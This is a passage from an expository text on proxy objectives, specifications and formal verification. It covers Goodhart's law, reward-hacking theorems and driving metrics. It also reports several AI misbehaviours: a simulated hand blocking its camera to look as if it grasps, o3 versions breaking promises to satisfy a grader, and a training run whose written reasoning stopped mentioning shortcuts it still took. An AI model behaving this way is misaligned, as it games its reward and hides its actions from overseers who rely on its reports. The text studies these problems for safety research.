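2. Their tool, Vehicle, translates this condition into the network's units. Positions from −4 to 4 meters become numbers from 0 to 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625.
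3. Marabou, a network verifier, proves that the actual network meets the translated condition.

Without such a tool, engineers usually write the condition separately for training, for the network verifier and for the program proof, and have to judge for themselves whether the three versions agree. The verifiers' common query language was another obstacle. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it handled only one network at a time, so it could not express a formula about both f and g. The version released in 2026 removed this restriction.

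Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is not easily applicable to computer vision because it does not supply definitions of objects. If the car in their example used a camera, someone would have to show that its position estimates are off by at most 0.25. Serrano and colleagues proved a bound of 0.25 meters in about half of their cells, but only for images from their generator. Engineers combining the two results would still have to measure how well those images match what the camera records.

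*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda co-written by Neider, recommends using large learned models as assistants rather than "trusted oracles". It proposes that a perception component report how uncertain it is and under what conditions it is reliable, and output "unknown" when those conditions fail. This would help with the snow-covered signs if g gave them low confidence scores. But if g classifies a snowy stop sign as a billboard with high confidence, it will not output "unknown", and the formula will still not require f to brake.

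## Why proxy objectives diverge from real goals: theorems and measurements

In the stop-sign example, engineers train a network and then verify it against a learned specification. They can also use a proxy earlier, as the objective that a computer optimizes when it trains a neural network or minimizes a stereo energy. A proxy's mistakes do more damage here, because a search for good scores also finds outputs that score well by mistake.

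The shape condition for doors accepted 100 of the 1,000 regions, and 60 of those were not doors. Suppose engineers give a robot one point for every region in its camera image that meets the condition, and train it to maximize its points. It could score by driving toward doors, but it can score more by parking in a library, where every region that meets the condition is a bookcase. The robot now determines what the camera sees, so the share of accepted regions that are not doors rises from 60% to 100%, even though the condition has not changed.

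### Goodhart's law

This effect is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as writing in 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. All but one of these vision examples are invented:

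- *Regressional*: The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose ten pedestrian detectors are each right 90% of the time, and engineers test each one on 100 photographs. The best of the ten will typically score about 94%, but it will still be right only 90% of the time on new photographs.
- *Extremal*: The proxy and the goal go together in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. On most roads, a brighter stripe is more likely to be lane paint, but the brightest stripe of all may be sunlight on a barrier.
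- *Causal*: The proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. This can work if one hospital treats more pneumonia, but moving a patient to another hospital would change the classifier's answer without changing her lungs.
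- *Adversarial*: Somebody exploits the proxy on purpose. A company selling a detector might find out which photographs the buyer will test it on and train it on those. The detector then gets a perfect score without being any better at finding pedestrians.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because people can estimate how much of a high score is luck and discount it. Engineers can also test the winning detector on new photographs. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the proxy fails outside the range where anyone has checked it.

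Optimizing a proxy too hard may only waste effort, as it mostly did with the stereo energies, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount.

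Suppose a pedestrian detector's confidence scores are usually about right, but a reflection gives one photograph in 10,000 a score that is far too high. The top tenth of the photographs by score will still mostly show pedestrians, but the single highest-scoring photograph will be the one with the reflection.

### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can be accurate about everything it measures and still leave out something people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this case in a simple model. The state of the world consists of several attributes, such as safety and speed, and a robot changes the state to increase a proxy. They assume that:

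- The true value is a continuous function that increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous, increases with every attribute it counts, and ignores at least one attribute.
- The robot eventually raises the proxy as far as the limits on resources allow.

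Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on one state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and get a higher score.

Suppose a car's computer has 16 milliseconds to process each image. It spends *a* milliseconds looking for vehicles and *b* looking for pedestrians. The true value is √*a* + √*b*, so extra time on either task helps less and less. The engineers' proxy counts only *a*.

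| Time on vehicles (a) | Time on pedestrians (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 5.46 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 4.00 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first. When a is 4 and b is 12, an extra millisecond adds about 0.25 to the real value if given to vehicles and about 0.14 if given to pedestrians, so moving time to vehicles raises it. When a and b are both 8, the two gains are equal, and moving any more time to vehicles lowers the real value. The proxy rises throughout, so engineers who watch only the proxy would see no sign of this decline. The final real value, 4, is the lowest possible when all 16 milliseconds are used.

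The true value cannot fall below 4 here because b cannot be less than 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which losses can be arbitrarily large. If, for every level of true value, the possible states that reach it form a bounded set, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value down to any given level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, such a loss is guaranteed only if the sets are bounded. Roughly, they are bounded when any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad.

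The assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources does not hold for every improvement. A sharper lens, for example, would help the car find both vehicles and pedestrians. But the theorem is about a robot that never stops optimizing, and once engineers have made all the improvements of this kind that they can, only tradeoffs remain.

### Proxies that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimize regardless of how the search proceeds. In their setting, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A *reward function* gives points for actions, and a policy's value is the average number of points it earns. A proxy reward and the true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy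 value can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

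The safe proxy becomes unsafe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 0.5 points both on the proxy and in value to the owner. Another robot always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0 points on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy ranks the first robot higher even though the second is worth more to the owner.

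Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If the available policies include an *open set*, roughly meaning that every action's probability can vary a little in any direction, then a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that gives every policy the same value provides no basis for choosing between them.

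A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward function sets the weights. If we picture policies as points on a map, each reward function defines a tilted plane above it, and the plane's height at each point is that policy's value. When two planes slope in different directions, there is always a small change in policy that raises the value under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

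Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still applies to the set of policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy, and to the set of policies that rarely act at random, because both contain open sets.

The result changes if there are only finitely many policies, as when engineers choose among five finished programs. For any true reward, there is then a safe proxy that does not give exactly the same ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a plane can only rise, fall or stay level, so any proxy either agrees with the true ranking, reverses it or is constant.

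This result does not help engineers who cannot write down the true reward, because the proof starts from that reward and gradually changes it until two policies tie. Engineers who train a policy in a simulator face a further problem, because the simulator may be wrong even if the reward is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a wrong simulator can also reverse the ranking of two policies, and that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. For simulators, even a finite set of policies offers no general guarantee.

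The definition of hackability is very strict, however, because it counts a pair of policies even if no training run would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would still count against the dishwashing reward. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse at the real goal than some reference policy. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens. In one set that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimizing hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

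### Good scores and bad driving

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with rewards from a learned model of people's judgments. The hand placed itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. Skalse and colleagues list this among notable cases of proxies leading to unintended behavior.

A single camera image does not show depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look like a hand around it. The reward relied on the domain assumption that a hand that looks closed around an object is holding it. This is reasonable when the hand is being controlled to grasp the object, but training rewarded the hand for looking closed around the ball even when it was not holding it.

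*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how accurately a common proxy predicts how well a network drives. The researchers trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. The proxy was a network's error on recorded drives, usually the average squared difference between its steering angle and that of an expert driver, which was a program with access to an exact map. The researchers then had each network attempt 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on, and counted how many it completed.

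The table shows how strongly the error correlated with success among the better half of the networks. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure of error | Recorded images | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---:|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
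| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. An average can hide such a difference. Suppose one network's steering is off by 1 degree in each of 1,000 images, alternately to the left and to the right. Another is perfect in 990 images and off by 10 degrees in the other ten, all during one turn. Both have an average squared error of 1, but the first network would make the car wobble slightly, while the second might steer it off the road.

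Recorded drives also don't show what happens after a mistake. If a network steers slightly too far to the left, the next recorded image still shows the road from the expert's position, whereas a real car would have drifted. Side cameras and disturbances probably help because they show the road as it would look from a car that has drifted.

Later studies confirmed that the simplest proxies are poor and found better ones. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 programs that plan a car's path. The average distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had almost no correlation with how well the programs drove in a simulator. A score based on collisions, progress and traffic rules had a correlation of 0.83. Also testing each program from other positions that the car might have reached four seconds later raised the correlation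 to 0.89.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems. The system that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. The paper gives the rank correlation as −0.36, though its printed figures give about −0.14, and neither is distinguishable from zero with only seven systems. Wang and colleagues also cite a network that received the car's own speed and acceleration but no images, and matched the best systems on a standard set of recorded drives.

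A score that includes safety and progress did better here too, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But it ranked SafeDrive third, while SafeDrive came fifth at driving. SafeDrive was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower driving rank to excessive caution.

The driving score is also a proxy. In one version of its rules, the simulator multiplies the score by 0.50 if the car hits a pedestrian and by 0.70 each time it drives too slowly. Driving too slowly twice multiplies the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting at least one score from recorded drives and one from a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car.

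### Training models to satisfy a grader

Many AI companies train language models by *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts many tasks, an automated *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader's score is a proxy for what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

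Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate what a grader rewards from what company leaders value. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value completing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks in which the model could either keep an explicit promise or break it to complete the task.

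They tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it saw any documents, the later version had already broken its promises at a rate close to 87%, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion had little effect. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest.

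These figures come from two versions of one model on one kind of task. On coding tasks where only style was at stake, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, but the trend varied from test to test. Another experiment compared an open model with a copy trained to cheat on tests, and the copy was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards leads to high scores on almost any task.

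Google reported a related failure in October 2026. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read the reasoning for signs that a model is taking shortcuts to get a high score. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning in one training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

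- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model's solutions had become worse, although its written reasoning made it look improved. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that it caused the extra shortcuts.

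Before the penalty, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning were a useful sign of misbehavior because training did not discourage them. A developer who wants to keep using this sign should avoid training against it, even though that leaves visible misbehavior unpunished.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

A proxy can still be useful if people do not optimize it too far. In the 16-millisecond example, engineers who start at 4 milliseconds and stop anywhere before 12 end up better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that small increases in the proxy also increase the true value, provided that the proxy counts the attributes in which extra resources currently do the most good and the robot does not waste resources. People can go further by changing the proxy as they go. For example, once both tasks get 8 milliseconds, the engineers should either stop optimizing or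 add pedestrians to the proxy.

The engineers can't tell from the proxy that they should stop at 8 milliseconds, so they need other information about the true value, such as how many pedestrians the car misses. The robot also has to work slowly enough for people to react.

Engineers can instead make the search less thorough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting optimization, including a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of a set of ordinary options, rather than always taking the one with the highest score. Suppose a lane finder proposes 1,000 curves, and the one with the highest score follows a sunlit barrier. A program that takes the best curve always follows the barrier, while one that picks at random from the top 100 does so 1% of the time. The random choice usually has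 a slightly lower score, and the protection works only if dangerous options are rare among the proposals.

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They still recommended optimizing a learned reward in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before anyone uses it.

### Testing a proxy against the outcome

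Breast cancer screening shows what such validation can involve. AI programs can help radiologists read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The number of cancers they detect together is an obvious proxy for how much screening helps patients, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding those does not help the patient. A test closer to the goal is whether fewer women develop *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

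*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial whose main outcome was interval cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, an AI program highlighted suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

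| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers, a statistically significant difference. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference of about 11 cancers between groups of about 53,000 women each. That difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse by this measure, but it does not show whether AI prevented any interval cancers.

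The share of cancers detected could have risen a good deal just because screening found more cancers, even without any drop in interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share detected would have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. The trial's other figures are somewhat encouraging. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the group without AI, and fewer large ones.

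Random assignment makes this a test of the proxy. If hospitals had chosen whether to use AI, those with better equipment might have adopted it first and had fewer interval cancers for that reason. Such a test is slow, however. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, an early analysis of the first 80,033 women reported detection rates, but researchers could count interval cancers only after two more years. Interval cancers are still a stand-in for deaths, and comparing deaths would take a much larger or longer trial.

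A newer version of an AI program can also improve on the easier measure alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial program on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest suspicion score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, it did so in 44.5% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

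## When AI writes the proofs: the specification as the remaining problem, 2024 to 2026

Many of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's complaints in 1979 were about how much work it takes to prove a program correct. For decades this was a fair complaint about computer-checked proofs too. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* quotes the computer scientist Nick Benton, who wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. AI systems can now do much of this work.

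### A proof in eleven days

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and the agents translated the published argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, by Anthropic's count. It is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the agents' platform.

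The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received £1 million for a five-year project to formalize a large part of a proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled Anthropic's code and that it "checks out". He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from it about the theorem, which they already believed, but learn a lot about what AI can now formalize.

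Readers can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines, as long as someone checks that the last line states Fermat's theorem. Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, and Buzzard ran it again. Lean would also have accepted a proof that the equation has no solutions with only a, b and c below 100 considered, but the comparator would have detected the difference. Checking this specification is easy because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means.

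Anyone who relies on a checked proof also relies on the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug, which its developers have since patched. The bug is no reason to doubt Anthropic's proof, which Buzzard says faithfully follows the early literature.

AI makes proofs easier to produce, which greatly helps engineers who already have the right specification. Engineers don't have one for pedestrian detection, so AI can now help them prove more quickly that a program meets the wrong specification.

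### A specification that can be finished

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and its specification is that the output is in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The table uses the input 3, 1, 2 to show what happens as engineers add conditions.

| Conditions on the output | A wrong output that they allow |
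|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | The empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it also comes from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input | None |

A *permutation* contains every number as many times as the input does, in any order. With this condition, the first number in the output must be the smallest in the input, the second the smallest of the rest, and so on. The specification therefore allows only the correct output for any list of numbers.

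Other sorting tasks may need more conditions. If a program sorts people by age, two people aged 40 can come out in either order, and some users will want them to stay in their original order. Users may also care about speed. Engineers can write these conditions down too.

No known condition would complete the door finder's specification in the same way. Sorting is easier to specify because "ascending" and "permutation" describe two lists in the computer's memory, whereas a door is a physical object outside it.

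### Testing a specification

AI systems increasingly write the specifications too, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls getting them right a "grand challenge". One approach is to test a specification much as programmers test a program.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed scoring a specification using a program's ordinary tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. The specification should accept every correct output. A tool then alters each output in up to five ways, and the specification's *completeness* is the share of altered outputs it rejects. A specification that accepts every output meets the first requirement but has a completeness of zero.

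In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the numbers two lists share. Every number in the output had to appear in both lists, and none could appear twice. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right output is [4, 5]. The specification rejects [6], but it accepts [4] or [5] because it doesn't require the output to include all the shared numbers. It would even accept an empty list, as would the first attempt at specifying a sort. Human reviewers had labeled this specification "strong", but its completeness was only 0.6.

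Lahiri managed to check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. The scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but at least three "strong" specifications were too weak. The tests also contained mistakes. In one case, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a good specification failed.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used similar tests in *Verus-SpecGym* to measure how well AI agents write specifications. For each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, the agent had to write a precondition and a postcondition. The paper illustrates the possible mistakes with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number is absent.

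| Mistake in the specification | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | It accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 as the answer for 24, which is not in the first list |
| The postcondition allows any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 |

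The first and last mistakes are more dangerous because they could let a faulty program pass verification. With the first, for example, a program that fails on every list containing repeated numbers could still pass. The other two mistakes would make a correct program fail verification.

A specification had to pass every test for its problem. There were about 230 tests per problem on average, many of them from contestants who were trying to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 57.8%. Without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%, so about a quarter of its specifications that passed the other tests accepted at least one of them.

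Writing a program was often easier for GPT-5.3 Codex than specifying it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. Some of the wrong specifications may reflect trouble with the specification language rather than the problem, although the agents had the language's documentation. The model also judged its own work poorly, approving 49 of 191 faulty specifications. Newer models probably do better on all of this. *VerusEval* (2026), a later benchmark, also evaluates specifications by more than whether a verifier accepts them.

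In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Swamy and Lahiri described in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* how they tested the specifications in a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and verified. Each test runs an algorithm on a small input and requires a proof, based only on the specification, that the output is right. For sorting, an agent had to prove that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. This proof would have been impossible if the specification had required only ascending order.

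The first round of tests found gaps in eight specifications. The one for a hash table, which stores items in a fixed number of slots, allowed the insertion program to report failure even when there was room, so a program that never stored anything would have met the specification. Another was for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. In a triangle whose links cost 1, 2 and 3, the answer is the two cheaper links. The agents couldn't prove this from the specification, which covered little more than the size of the output and a few of its values. They later strengthened the specification and completed the proof.

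Swamy and Lahiri warn that the other 44 specifications may also have gaps, because small tests don't cover everything. They also warn that agents might fit a specification to its test, for example by specifying a sort only for lists of three numbers, though they had not seen this happen.

Engineers can also test vision specifications using labeled regions, as with the door finder, but fixing the mistakes they find is harder. For at least 86% of the Codeforces problems, at least one model wrote a specification that passed every test. No choice of limits on height and width would make the door finder's specification pass every test, because some bookcases have the same proportions as doors.

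### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems supply three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
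- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model contains the domain assumptions, and the safety specification is usually a requirement because it describes effects in the world.

Their main argument is that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. Even if it doesn't, the results may not hold when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low on those roads, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. The test is also weaker than it sounds, since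 a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of passing it.

They use bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but as engineers understood structures better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. As in Certified Control, a complicated program can supply the evidence while a much simpler one checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, however hard it was to find. Progress in AI mathematics has made this part of the plan look much more practical than it did in 2024.

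### What the model leaves uncertain

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the world model. It can include probabilities where people know them. Where they don't, as with much human behavior, it can include a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier has to prove that the system is safe for every one of them. Nora Ammann, a co-author, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model has to be true but not exact. For example, it can give an upper limit on a temperature without predicting the temperature.

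Suppose a delivery robot can always stop within two seconds, and its model assumes only that nearby people move at up to 3 meters per second in any direction. A person can cover at most 6 meters while the robot stops. If the robot begins to stop before anyone is closer than 6 meters plus its own stopping distance, it will have stopped before anyone can reach it. This can be proved without predicting where anyone will walk. But the robot would hardly move in a crowded shop, and a child on a bicycle could break the assumption by going faster than 3 meters per second.

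The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe under the model is safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a car makes ten decisions per second, or 36,000 per hour, and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour is about 96.5%, even if the proof is flawless. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in 36 million. The verifier can calculate this bound, but someone has to estimate ε from experience with the world.

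Ammann suggests two ways to limit the damage from a wrong model. Developers can verify a system for a short period at a time and shut it down unless they can verify it again. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a more cautious controller when they differ.

### Objections and replies

In a 2024 critique that Ammann quotes at length, Andrew Dickson argued that such guarantees could cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representations of the world. His example was NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

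Dickson also thought the proposal's supporters were promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the paper, because a safety specification can include probabilities of harm. The reply is right about the paper, but a guarantee that the failure rate is below 1% still depends on the world model.

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made related objections to treating formal verification as a solution to AI safety. He maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification as one method among several. His first objection is that large neural networks are far too big for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but says the plan is to verify what the network proposes to do, using a formal model of its surroundings.

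Hatfield-Dodds's second point is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He cites a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro about DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order. He takes it to mean that a machine would have to prove its DNA safe for humans, which would require biology far beyond what is now known.

Omohundro, who is also an author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that they had proposed something much narrower. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and a "gatekeeper" program would stop the machine from making anything else. He argued that engineers in every field deal with a complicated world by designing systems simple enough to analyze. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make a chip's behavior predictable.

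This is a good reply because engineers can state the condition "the machine makes only sequences on the list" exactly, which they can't do for "the machine makes nothing harmful". The list still depends on biologists' judgment, but other biologists can inspect it. However, a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval. A list of forbidden pathogens would avoid this delay, but a slightly altered pathogen might not be on it.

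Ammann defends a more ambitious condition, that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, because such a virus can't infect people. Checking this would require modeling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, which is far less work than simulating a body. Ammann admits that this is beyond current capabilities and that the condition would also block some useful gene therapies. It would not rule out other harms, such as a virus that destroys crops.

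Hatfield-Dodds's third point concerns proposals to have AI build verified software tools instead of giving it general abilities. He expects machine learning to outperform such tools at many tasks, and he thinks people would soon turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action and passing the answer to a robot. Gatekeepers partly address this, because one attached to a DNA machine works no matter which AI system sends the order. But it protects only against harm done through that machine.

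### How much of the world fits into the assumptions

Neither side disputes Smith and Fetzer's point from the 1980s that a proof about a model can't by itself guarantee what happens in the world. They disagree about how much of the physical world people can describe in assumptions that are true and strong enough to prove something useful.

Omohundro is the most optimistic. He thinks any complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe against a powerful AI, and he accuses De Millo, Lipton and Perlis of setting computer science back by decades. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible. He welcomed the plan for monitors, but noted that they would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

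Recent progress in AI mathematics is only weak evidence on this question. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with the harder work of modeling and specification. The Fermat proof supports his prediction about proofs. Results on Codeforces problems suggest that AI can also help with specifications, but those problems come with complete written rules and involve no sensors or people.

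The evidence from physical systems is mixed. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber. The researchers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. A simple model can therefore capture a complicated physical process well enough to be useful, but this one had no proven limit on its error. Certified Control's lidar test came closer to a guarantee because it assumed little more than that a beam stops at the first solid object. The same team found no comparable assumption for lane lines.

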